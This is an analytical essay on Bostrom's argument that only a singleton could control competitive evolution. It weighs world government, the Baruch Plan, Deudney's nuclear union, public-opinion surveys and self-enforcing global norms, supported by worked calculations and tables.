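Bostrom rejects prevention as a main strategy. Error-correcting codes could reduce random copying mistakes to almost nothing, but new kinds of agent also emerge through learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules. Stopping all of these might require a frozen society in which nobody could experiment. Some people alive today would also make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if they could, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear. He would keep prevention for clear cases, such as a law against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

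Laws and institutions already change what succeeds. A government could ban outsourcing, but would lose its benefits. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues only where it brings the greatest returns. The policy need not favour eudaemonic agents everywhere. Unconscious robots that owned property, for example, could add enough to the world's total resources to leave eudaemonic agents better off.

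Bostrom gives several reasons why a free market might fail to preserve eudaemonic minds, even if people who value them could pay for them. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents might rob the eudaemonic ones or lobby for unfair laws. Eudaemonic agents might change their values over time, or have descendants who do not share them. A million people might all want eudaemonic minds to exist in the distant future, yet each might contribute nothing because one contribution makes no noticeable difference.

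The argument for a singleton depends on who imposes the tax. A single country could impose it within its borders, but it would lose some productivity. Rivals without the tax would grow faster, and in the long run the country would dwindle, disappear or repeal its policy, because selection would now act among countries. Leaders who foresaw this might drop the policy at once. A singleton has no outside competitors, so selection could not act against it at a higher level.

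### A worked example

Suppose one type of agent grows by 3 per cent a year and starts at 1 per cent of the population, while the other 99 per cent grows by 2 per cent. The ratio of fast to slow agents after t years is

(1/99) × (1.03/1.02)^t

The two types are equal in number when this ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln(1.03/1.02), or about 471 years. The change is easy to miss at first because the fast type still makes up less than 7 per cent of the population after 200 years. After about 942 years it makes up 99 per cent.

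If resources are unlimited, the slow type grows more than 11,000-fold during the first 471 years, even as its share falls. If the world can support only a fixed total and the fast type keeps the same relative advantage, the slow type falls from 99 per cent of that total to 1 per cent in 942 years and eventually dies out.

A tax that takes a third of the fast type's growth stops this, because it leaves the fast type growing at 2 per cent. A government that gives the revenue to the slow type can set a lower rate. When each type is half the population, for instance, a tax of one sixth is enough, because it leaves the fast type growing at 2.5 per cent and the subsidy raises the slow type to the same rate.

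Now suppose that every country imposes the one-third tax except for a region with 1 per cent of the world's population, all of the fast type. The region grows by 3 per cent a year and everyone else by 2 per cent, so it contains half the world's population after 471 years, the same as if there were no tax anywhere. If only one in a hundred of the region's inhabitants is of the fast type, those people start as one in 10,000 of the world's population and reach half in about 944 years. Starting with a hundred times fewer untaxed people of the fast type therefore only doubles the wait. The wait could be much shorter for digital minds, because if the growth rates were weekly instead of yearly, 471 years would become 471 weeks, or about nine years.

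The calculation leaves out where these agents live. Growth of 3 per cent a year for 471 years multiplies a population by more than a million, and no region could support that many agents on its own land. To keep growing, the population would have to settle empty territory or obtain its neighbours' resources. The case for a singleton therefore depends on how much empty territory there is, and on whether a slower-growing society can keep what it has.

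### The race for empty territory

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race to colonise space, to work out whether a wave of alien colonists could have passed through this part of the universe without leaving obvious signs. In the model, colonists land at "oases" such as stars, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so whoever lands first keeps it. The model assumes that colonists start with varied values or that their values can change, that each colony chooses its own strategy, and that technology has stopped improving.

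A colony's expected number of successful daughter colonies at the edge of settlement is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources it has available for seeds, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. Suppose a colony can afford 1,000 seeds and one in ten survives, so that G is 100. A rival could launch sooner or send its seeds farther, accept heavier losses, and still have descendants ahead of everyone else. This pressure continues until G falls to 1. At the leading edge, only one of all the seeds from each oasis then survives to found another colony, and settlement advances at the fastest speed that colonists can sustain.

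Colonists who preferred to stop and build a lasting civilization would not be at the front. Those who fell behind would probably inherit the values of ancestors who had raced, and would hurry to catch up. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The process is less destructive than the paper's title suggests, because colonists in a hurry ignore resources that support only slow growth. A slower wave might use those resources later, and Hanson says that ignoring slower waves is perhaps the most serious gap in his model. The model also leaves out coordination among colonies. Hanson (2008) writes that the behaviour of humanity's descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

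Selection also needs many generations to have much effect. *Space races* notes that settlers in Hanson's model make many short hops, whereas long-range colonization would involve few generations and limited resources, so competition might lead to different strategies. A civilization that settled distant galaxies directly might therefore arrive with its original values intact.

An agreement might be enough to slow a race of this kind, since many of the racers would prefer to go slower. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes such races from cases in which good values are themselves a handicap. Usually they need not be, because an agent with good values can copy whatever its rivals do to gain resources and spend the resources on good things afterwards. Carlsmith's exception is the "locust", an agent that wants only to consume resources as fast as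 possible. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, which no agent with a use for the galaxy would want. A locust would therefore gain nothing from a truce that preserved the galaxy, although an agent that wanted to make paperclips would benefit. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require substantial constraints on competition, at least against locusts, despite the risks. It is unclear whether anyone would build a locust, or whether selection would produce one before the available galaxies ran out.

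### Three ways to avoid an unchosen future

Competition has already changed human life in ways few people wanted. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of agriculture as an example. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi answers that it was not really a mistake, because people in the Stone Age had no means of deciding together and so nobody chose it.

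He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied doesn't count, and neither does competition that people set up for a purpose, such as an election. An evolutionary future could become permanent if technology stopped changing and the most competitive practices stayed in place. Competition could also change what people want, so that even if their descendants later gained control of events, they would choose something that people today would not.

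Modern societies often seem free to ignore competition. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it might make them richer. Assadi doubts that this freedom will last. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only a limited amount of wealth, incomes must eventually stop rising, and population growth might then bring them down to subsistence. Rapid technological change has also protected inefficient practices, because the conditions for success change before the most efficient practice can spread. Once technology changes more slowly, selection will have time to replace inefficient practices with efficient ones.

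Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could ban a practice that gave an advantage but led to an outcome nobody wanted. The government would have to last, because even a million years is only a tiny fraction of the time for which the Earth can still support life.

Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered fishing spots. They drew lots for starting spots and moved one spot along each day. They watched one another, and no outside authority had to enforce the rules. Great powers find such bargains harder to make, partly because they hide information and cannot easily commit to keeping them.

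The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a society ignore its competitors because they could not conquer or displace it. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life while farmers spread across the continents, because for a long time farmers could not reach them.

Multilateral coordination is only partly an alternative to a singleton. If it covered the whole world and could reliably settle any dispute, it would come close to the stable alliance or the self-enforcing moral code that Bostrom lists as possible singletons. A narrower agreement that controlled a few practices and left taxes and territory to states would not be a singleton by his 2005 definition, and a world of impregnable independent societies certainly would not be one.

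If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi does not defend a particular estimate, so the following numbers are invented. If the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, their product is 15 per cent. This assumes that humanity neither goes extinct nor loses control to AI before competition has had its full effect. If there is a 20 per cent chance of one of these happening first, the figure falls to 12 per cent.

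This is a lower bound because a condition could be present and still fail to help. A world government, for example, might not try to control competition, or might not know which practices to ban. To bring the product below 1 per cent, someone would have to be about 99 per cent sure of one condition, or about 79 per cent sure of each in turn. Assadi aims to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility.

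The bound depends on the assumption of inevitability, but competition might happen to lead to a future that most people would have chosen anyway. If the chance of that were 25 per cent, the 12 per cent would fall to 9.

### Would strong defences be enough?

Bostrom's argument assumes that faster-growing powers will eventually displace slower-growing ones. Suppose that in the worked example the countries with the tax own 99 per cent of all territory and nobody can take it from them. The untaxed region can then expand only within its own 1 per cent, and its neighbours can stay inefficient indefinitely. Bostrom accepts that strict property rights might confine the damage to resources that eudaemonic agents did not own at the start.

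Even with strong defences, resources that nobody yet owns would go to whoever arrived first, so how much is protected depends on how much territory people with good values hold when defence becomes strong. Assadi suggests that they might compete as hard as anyone at first and turn to their real aims once they were safe. This would take great patience, and *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, a post on Hanson's blog, collects evidence that plans with distant rewards seldom pay off. Big, slow projects tend to fail, and families that become rich often lose their wealth within three generations. Religions and ideologies are an exception, since their followers work hard to teach the young and win converts. This evidence comes from people who die and leave their plans to others, so it may not apply to digital minds that need not age. Assadi thinks advanced AI systems might preserve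 complex values indefinitely, and might even return to an earlier state if their goals drifted.

Nobody knows whether future technology will favour defence. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, which would make each group safe from the rest. For the period before that, a commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that defence was about 80 per cent likely to have the advantage in space, and that ignoring locusts would therefore lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The 20 per cent figure seems too low, because locusts could take unclaimed galaxies even if everyone else's defences were perfect.

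Borders would also give no protection against some dangers. One example, raised in the discussion of the talk, is vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything and that an agent with few resources might be able to start. Preventing it could require policing everywhere, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario.

Safety from outsiders would not stop evolution within a society. Each society would still need taxes, laws and police to keep its own non-eudaemonic agents in check, so a defensive advantage would replace one authority over the world with many secure local authorities. Cruel governments would be as hard to remove as kind ones. The advantage would also have to last, and the Andaman Islanders lost theirs when ships improved.

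So Bostrom overstates his case when he says that only a singleton could control evolution. His view is more plausible if attackers have the advantage, or if most of what matters lies in unclaimed territory.

### Would an unchosen future be bad?

Assadi argues only that what succeeds is different from what is good, and that it would be strange if the two always coincided. He does not define an evolutionary future as bad. If the best possible future is far better than a merely good one, missing it might count as an existential catastrophe even if most people were content. He leaves the question of how good or bad an evolutionary future would be to later work.

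In *Why might the future be good*, Paul Christiano expects the future to be much more altruistic than the present, rather than sinking into cutthroat competition. He argues that selection favours patience. On his view, the people with the most influence in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then, and concern for one's own comfort will gradually lose out. However, a patient agent isn't necessarily a kind one.

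*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk from December 2025, goes further and treats competition as the source of human values. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean with few obvious niches, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which keeps many species alive. Among humans, groups that cooperated beat individuals who did not. On this view, kindness evolved because it helped people cooperate, and anger because it led them to punish cheats.

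According to the talk, this process requires agents to have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They must also be able to gain from trade, communicate, and remember who cheated. Finally, they must be too limited to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, because otherwise they would have no use for a general rule against stealing. Advanced AI systems might not meet these conditions. Some could become far stronger than the rest, merge with one another, or calculate every time whether cheating would benefit them. A singleton would remove the balance of power, so the speaker thinks it is very important that a singleton has good values from the start.

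The plankton are weak evidence against Bostrom, who already accepts that competition can produce variety and complexity. He worries that the result might contain nobody who could enjoy it, and the variety of plankton doesn't address that worry. The origin of human kindness is better evidence, but it shows only what competition produced among creatures of similar strength who depended on one another, not that kindness would survive once the strongest agents no longer needed anyone else.

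Assadi suspects that preventing an evolutionary future would be difficult, because if competition overwhelms deliberate choice, a deliberate effort to stop it will probably fail too. Promoting a world government could also make a permanent global tyranny more likely, and he thinks multilateral coordination may be more promising.

His own historical example weighs against trying to control evolution. Farming made life worse for many of the first farmers. Yet hardly anyone alive today would exist without it, and most people now are richer, healthier and longer-lived than nearly all of their ancestors. If hunter-gatherers had been able to form a world council, it might have seen how thin and sickly the first farmers were and banned farming permanently.

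## Could a world government be such a singleton?

A council of hunter-gatherers could have banned farming only if distant bands had obeyed it. A world government would have the same difficulty with the great powers, so a parliament and a constitution would not be enough to make it a singleton. Assadi uses the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state, a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical force within a territory, and extends the territory to every place that humans control. To pass Bostrom's test, a world government would need four things:

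1. Final authority, so that its decision stands when a powerful state disagrees.
2. Control of the most destructive weapons, so that nobody can use them against it.
3. Revenue that its members cannot cut off.
4. Security against secession and revolt.

The UN Security Council has none of these, and the five permanent members that can veto its orders own nearly all of the world's nuclear weapons.

The European Union comes closer in some ways. Its law overrides national law in the fields it covers, and it runs trade policy for all its members. But its members have been slowest to give up control over their armed forces, as the political scientist Alexander Wendt points out in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015). The EU's budget is only about 1 per cent of its members' combined income, and they must all agree before it can raise money in a new way. Any member can also leave,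 as the United Kingdom did in 2020.

Some governments support global taxes. The Global Governance Forum's *Public Support for a World Parliament is Surprisingly Strong and Widespread* mentions that Kenya's president, William Ruto, has promoted a world tax on financial transactions or carbon emissions, and that African leaders included both ideas in a joint declaration. But if national governments collected such a tax, they could still withhold the revenue.

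The early United States had the same problem. Between 1781 and 1789, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax their citizens, and Assadi is unsure whether the country was then one state or many. The constitution that followed gave Congress the power to tax, but whether states could secede remained unsettled until the Civil War, which killed more than 600,000 people.

### A full world state or a minimal one

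A full world state could pass laws on any subject, while a minimal one would deal only with dangers that threaten everyone, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The argument from catastrophic risk supports only the minimal kind, whereas the argument about competition and human values would require wider powers, including economic ones.

Wendt describes a minimal world state that controls only organised violence. Countries would keep their own policies on education, taxation and culture. They could also keep their own armed forces, much as American states have police and national guards, but they would need permission from a world body, perhaps a stronger United Nations, to use them against each other.

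No American state has nuclear weapons, which weakens this comparison. If China and the United States kept their arsenals, the world body could refuse either of them permission to attack but could not safely punish them for disobeying. Wendt says the body would need the power to back up its authority, and against a nuclear state that seems to require taking control of the state's arsenal or dismantling it.

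A government with few responsibilities can still be very intrusive. To stop anyone from making a deadly pathogen, it might have to inspect every biology laboratory on Earth. It would need courts, a budget and enough force to defeat any member that resisted.

### Despotism or civil war

Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument against a world state in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He believed that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a single power ruling everyone would become a "soulless despotism" and eventually collapse into anarchy. He proposed a voluntary league of independent republics instead. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, caution that Kant's view was more complex than people often suggest. Kant also says in *Toward Perpetual Peace* that reason favours a world republic, but that states will not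 accept one, so he recommends the league.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls followed Kant in expecting a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire troubled by frequent civil wars as regions and peoples fought for their freedom.

It is hard to guard a world government against both despotism and civil war. A large central army would help hold the world together, but it would also help a despot. If the provinces had their own armies, they could resist a despot but could also fight one another.

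Kant's worry about size is less convincing than it was in 1795, when the world had about a billion people. India now has more than 1.4 billion, with many languages and religions, and is a federal democracy. But forming a world government would also require persuading nuclear powers to disarm, which India did not have to do.

### The nuclear one-worlders

The atomic bomb persuaded many people that the risk of despotism was worth taking. The political scientist Daniel Deudney (2024), in *Global Governance and International Cooperation*, a volume edited by Richard Falk and Augusto Lopez-Claros, calls them "nuclear one-worlders". They believed that states could no longer protect their people, and that a nuclear war would come soon unless the world changed its political order. In the 1940s, almost all of them thought this required a world state, but they disagreed about what kind:

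- James Burnham, an American political writer, wanted the United States to destroy the Soviet Union quickly, while it alone had the bomb, and then to form a world government.
- A committee in Chicago drafted a constitution for a democratic world federation with the full powers of a state.
- The "minimal" federalists wanted a world state that had a monopoly of nuclear weapons and no other powers.
- Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations, thought a world state was necessary but would be impossible until people felt the kind of loyalty to the world that they felt to their nations.

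Deudney writes that they all saw the danger of despotism and proposed many checks and balances, but none of these seemed strong enough to rely on.

The war they expected has not happened. Many strategists credit deterrence, because starting a nuclear war would be suicidal. Deudney replies that luck played a large part. Records released in recent decades show that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 came closer to nuclear war than people had thought, and there have been many accidents with nuclear weapons. About eighty years of peace is evidence against the most urgent warnings. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been less than 2 per cent. But at 1 per cent a year, it would have been about 45 per cent, so the peace is only weak evidence about whether the risk is that low or lower still.

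### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 governments discussed putting nuclear weapons under a world authority. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January, set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how. In March, American advisers including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer produced the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They thought inspection alone would fail, because the same plants could make reactor fuel or material for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess a government's intentions. They proposed that an international body should own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. A government running its own dangerous plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The international body's plants would be spread among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would still have some and would have time to respond.

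President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the Commission, which he did on 14 June. Baruch kept the main idea that an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. He added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working.

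Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Arrangements for control would come later, and the veto would stay.

Each side wanted an order of steps that left the other exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its mines and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without a reliable way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. Under either plan, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb.

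The dispute over the veto was equally hard to settle. A veto would have let the Soviet Union or the United States break the agreement and block its own punishment, but without it, a Council in which the United States had more friends could have approved a war against the Soviet Union. Punishing a great power would have meant war under any voting rules. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the March report, thought Baruch's clause on punishment added nothing to the treaty and would make Soviet acceptance even less likely.

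At the end of December, the Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never put it into effect. Negotiations were deadlocked by 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Better drafting might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks.

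The authority Baruch proposed would not have been a singleton, because it would have had no power beyond atomic energy and would have depended on national armies, above all the American one, to enforce its rules. The plan's failure is still discouraging for those hoping for a singleton, because circumstances were favourable in some respects. Only one state had atomic weapons, it had very few, and the worst war in history had just ended. But the two states that had to agree deeply distrusted each other, and a less hostile pair might have found a way to disarm in stages.

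### Deudney's alternative

Deudney proposes controlling nuclear weapons without a world state, through a union of states bound by a constitution. No member could keep nuclear weapons ready for use, and no central body could have more than a minimal capacity for violence. Members could withdraw. He compares states in the nuclear age to eggs that would break if they collided, and the union to an egg carton that keeps them apart.

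The plan begins with the material for bombs. Deudney estimates that the world's weapons-grade uranium and plutonium would roughly fill a high-school gymnasium, and the material gives off radiation that inspectors can detect. States would list what they have, stop making more and dismantle their weapons. Each member would keep the means to rebuild some weapons, in isolated and heavily protected sites that the others could monitor. No state could then launch a sudden attack or gain much by cheating, because the others would notice the cheating and rebuild their own weapons.

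Within each country, more than one authority would have to agree before anyone could use a nuclear weapon. Leaders who broke the rules would be personally liable under criminal law. States would hold weapons tests jointly or publish the results, and open their research laboratories to one another. Deudney suggests that leaders should occasionally watch a nuclear explosion from as close as is safe, so that they don't forget what the weapons do.

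Jebari and Adler count this arrangement as a world system of governance. It would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because the union could not control taxation or territory, or stop a member from leaving. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Deudney's system would give the other members time to respond to a withdrawal, but two frightened states might then race to rebuild their nuclear weapons, and the winner would briefly have a monopoly.

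The plan also relies on plutonium being scarce and requiring large plants to produce. A pathogen can multiply in a small laboratory, so Deudney's union would be much better suited to preventing Bostrom's "safe first strike" than to stopping a few people with a deadly virus.

| Proposal | Who would hold nuclear weapons? | Would it be a singleton? |
|---|---|---|
| Burnham's world government | The United States | Yes, if it could keep down every revolt |
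| The Chicago federation | The world government | Yes, if no province could defy it |
| Minimal federalism | The world government | Doubtful, because it would have no other powers |
| Wendt's minimal state | Member states could keep their armed forces | Only if it could overpower any member |
| Deudney's union | Nobody would have any ready for use | No |

### Is a world state inevitable?

Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State is Inevitable* that the present system of independent states will eventually produce a world state, which he defines as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years, but he puts a question mark after the figure and says that his theory does not depend on it.

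His argument combines a force that acts on people, the desire for recognition, with one that acts on the whole system, rivalry between states. People want others to recognise them as having rights and standing, both as individuals and as members of a group, and will sometimes die for this. A group denied recognition will fight for it, and holding the group down takes a lot of effort and resources. Dominating others is also unsatisfying in the end, because recognition from people one looks down on is worth little. So only equal, mutual recognition is stable. Meanwhile, rivalry leads states to develop more destructive weapons, until war between equals becomes ruinous. New technology also makes it possible to govern larger areas.

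Wendt expects the world to pass through five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and finally a world state. When states recognise each other's right to exist, they fight for more limited aims. Later they settle disputes peacefully and join forces against any state that attacks another. As Jebari and Adler explain his argument, a state could still opt out at that point, but people want recognition as an enforceable right, which only a world state could guarantee.

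Wendt compares this process to the growth of a puppy, which doesn't try to become a dog but will become one unless disease or death intervenes. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know how puppies develop from watching many of them grow up, while there is only one international system to observe and nobody has seen one reach maturity.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that very little apart from death is beyond human free will. The objection is awkward for Wendt, a leading constructivist, because constructivists explain world politics by shared ideas, which people can change. Wendt accepts that people's choices affect how a world state forms and how quickly, but he doesn't think they can prevent it.

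The desire for recognition can also break states up, because a people that feels ignored often demands a country of its own. Wendt counts the growth in the number of states since 1945 as evidence for his theory, presumably because former colonies were winning recognition. But he has to explain why people who fought for independence would give it up.

His 2015 talk tries to fill this gap with a moral argument. Democracy requires those in power to answer to the people they affect, yet the Iraqis had no say when the United States invaded their country in 2003. Liberals also believe in freedom of movement and equal opportunity, but borders deny both to people born in poor countries. Wendt concludes that even a peaceful world of liberal democracies would be unstable because it would contradict its own principles. This may be a good reason to want a world state, but it is weaker as a prediction,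 because voters in rich democracies have lived with the contradiction for generations and many want stricter borders.

### The falling number of independent societies

Wendt also appeals to a long historical trend. He cites an estimate that there were 600,000 independent political units 5,000 years ago, most of them tribes, and there are now fewer than 200 states. He says that anyone who denies a world state is coming must believe this consolidation will stop.

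The trend gives a much later date than his guess. A fall from 600,000 to 200 in 5,000 years is about 0.16 per cent a year, which halves the number about every 433 years. At that rate, getting from 200 to one would take roughly another 3,300 years. To get there in 200 years, the number would have to fall about 16 times as fast as its historical average. The projection also depends on the starting point, which is very uncertain. If the 600,000 units existed 3,000 years ago rather than 5,000, the remaining time drops to about 2,000 years.

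It has more serious problems than the arithmetic. It counts a tribe of a few hundred people and a country of a billion as one unit each, so most of the fall comes from the disappearance of tiny societies. That is weak evidence about whether China and the United States would ever merge. No state has ever ruled the whole world, as Assadi points out, so the last step would be unlike all the earlier ones.

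### How a world government might form

States might create a world government by consent. Jebari and Adler think that if a world system of governance emerges at all, it will probably do so within a few centuries. They base the peaceful version of their case on liberal theories of international relations. Trade makes war more expensive and creates a need for shared rules. International institutions are hard to set up but easy to maintain, so states tend to stay in them. Democracies rarely fight each other, so the spread of democracy should make trust easier. Global trade grew from about 25 per cent of world GDP in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022, and new bodies such as the International Criminal Court appeared.

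John Mearsheimer, a prominent critic of this view, argues that international institutions mostly reflect the interests of powerful states, and that a state that values its independence won't submit to them. Recent events give him some support. Deudney describes how much of the arms control that ended the Cold War has collapsed since about 2000, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its trade with Europe.

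The liberal forecast would also fall short of a singleton even if it came true. Jebari and Adler say it ends in a close union of states like the European Union, which they treat as equivalent to a world state for the purpose of reducing extinction risk. But members of such a union could keep their own armies and could leave. States have most resisted going further and accepting a final authority above them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it finds trying to build a bomb, but it has no forces to stop that country.

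A catastrophe might make governments more willing to form a world government. The First World War led to the League of Nations and the Second to the United Nations. Ghassim and Pauli add the International Criminal Court, which followed the Rwandan genocide and the wars in Yugoslavia. But all these bodies left the great powers in control of their own forces, and COVID-19 killed millions of people without leading to a world government. It might take a much larger disaster, perhaps of the kind that a world government is supposed to prevent, and the survivors might blame each other for it.

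The other possibility is conquest. Assadi suggests that one country might grow so much faster than the rest that it could overpower them. Britain went from about 1 per cent of the world economy to about 15 per cent during the industrial revolution, and he thinks a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent now to, say, 95 per cent. That figure seems too high, because a country that outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, about 17, would end up with roughly 76 per cent.

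Even an enormous economy might not be enough to dominate the world. North Korea's economy is about one-twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has great influence because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. If only one country could block nuclear missiles, it might conquer the world with a much smaller economic lead. Mearsheimer thinks oceans make global dominance practically impossible. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones and cyber weapons have made distance less of a barrier. These technologies would help to defeat a distant country, but their reply doesn't address the separate problem of governing it against its people's will.

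### Do people want one?

Morgenthau doubted that people would feel enough loyalty to the world to accept a world state. Ghassim and Pauli tested public support in an experiment on more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, which together have 54 per cent of the world's population. The main surveys took place online between 2018 and 2021. The researchers randomly assigned people to read different descriptions of a world government and asked how strongly they supported or opposed setting one up, with six possible answers and no neutral option.

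One group read only about "a world government". Another read about a democratic world government that would represent people worldwide "through free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation". A third group read about a world government with the right and power to deal with issues such as climate change, world poverty and international peace, while national governments stayed in charge of everything that was not global. Other groups read versions that mentioned the coronavirus pandemic or combined these features. The table shows the percentage who supported each version.

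| Description of the world government | Each country counts equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Deals with global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Deals with COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and deals with global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and deals with COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

Most people in 11 of the 17 countries rejected the version without details. But the democratic version that dealt with global issues had majority support everywhere except the United States. Support was between 75 and 82 per cent in seven countries, including India, Egypt and South Korea, and 56 per cent in Russia. In the United States, 55 per cent opposed this version and 70 per cent opposed the one without details. Support was generally lower in richer, freer and more powerful countries, whose consent would matter most.

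The random assignment makes it fairly clear that the extra details raised support, but the overall levels of support are less certain. China and India have two-thirds of the surveyed countries' combined population, so the last column depends mainly on about 2,300 people there. The American result is also imprecise. Nearly a third of the 1,063 Americans gave no answer, and if the rest were spread evenly over four versions, fewer than 200 answered each question. The margin of error would then be about 7 percentage points, so although 55 per cent of respondents opposed the fullest version, most Americans might not have. It is much clearer that most Americans opposed an unspecified world government, since 70 per cent of respondents did.

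Other surveys find similar goodwill. WFM Canada's *International Poll*, published by a group that campaigns for world federation, reports that people consistently prefer binding global decisions to purely voluntary agreements. However, the wording in Ghassim and Pauli's experiment didn't mention drawbacks such as a world tax, the loss of a country's nuclear weapons or a ban on leaving. There may not be much demand for change either. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* reports that, in a survey of similar size, most people didn't regard the way the world is now governed as highly undemocratic.

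### Would citizens keep their power?

In a world parliament with 1,000 seats shared out by population, each member would represent about 8 million people, compared with about 2.7 million in India's lower house and fewer than 800,000 in the American House of Representatives. The United States would have about 42 seats and China about 170. One person's vote would have hardly any effect, as is already the case in large countries. A harder problem is that voters who share no language or news media would struggle to learn what their government was doing and organise to replace it.

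Some people would fear the other voters more than the government. Of the people in Ghassim and Pauli's 17 countries, only about 16 per cent live in countries that Freedom House rates as free. The other countries include India, which is rated partly free but holds competitive elections, so a world majority wouldn't necessarily be hostile to democracy. Still, a group that lost every vote on the issues most important to it would have little reason to feel that it shared in humanity's power.

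Leaving most decisions to national governments would help, but somebody would have to decide which issues were global. If the world government decided this itself, its powers could keep growing. For instance, it could claim authority over energy, farming and transport because they all affect the climate.

If elections worked, citizens of a world government would also gain a kind of collective power that nobody has now. At present, the most powerful states can do great harm to people who have no vote in them. The Iraqis in Wendt's example would at least have had representatives in a world parliament.

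People under a world government could not leave it. Today, dissidents can flee abroad, and people who see that another country is better governed can demand the same at home. Under a minimal world state, people could still move between countries with very different laws, and countries could be free to quit any common institution that did not deal with catastrophic weapons. But the world government could hardly let a country opt out of the rules on such weapons, because that would bring back the danger it was set up to remove.

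Elections protect citizens only if governments that lose them have to leave office. When a national leader refuses to leave, opponents can organise abroad, and other governments can cut off trade or send the opponents weapons. A world president who refused to leave would face no foreign governments and might command the strongest army on Earth. If the constitution gave the provinces enough force to remove him, they might also be able to break up the world government. Otherwise, the outcome would depend on whether his own officers obeyed him.

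## Could enforced global norms do the work without a government?

If states enforced the same rules on one another, they might get the coordination of a world government without creating an office that a despot could seize. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, whose followers favour one another, is one such arrangement. It works only if enough agents join and they can tell who is complying.

### The tipping point

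Suppose a state gains g by breaking the code, and others find out with probability q. If every other state enforced the code, a state caught breaking it would lose s, through lost trade, aid and military support. If only a share x of them enforce it, the loss is xs. The expected penalty is therefore qxs, and compliance pays when

qxs > g, or x > g/(qs)

With g = 2, q = 0.5 and s = 8, the threshold is 2/(0.5 × 8), or one half.

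| Share of states that enforce the code | Expected penalty | Net gain from breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | +1 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −1 |
| 100% | 4 | −2 |

If every state that complies with the code also enforces it, and no other state does, the same states with the same interests could end up with universal compliance or none, depending on how many enforce it at the start. If fewer than half do, states gain by breaking it. Some compliant states then give up, which shrinks the penalty and tempts others to give up, until nobody follows the code. If more than half do, states lose by breaking it, so violators start to comply and the penalty grows until everybody complies. At exactly half, a single state changing its mind could decide the outcome.

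Better detection lowers the threshold. If the others catch 80 per cent of violations instead of half, the threshold falls to 31 per cent of states. But if they catch only 20 per cent, the expected penalty is 1.6 even when every state enforces the code, so the code would collapse from any starting point.

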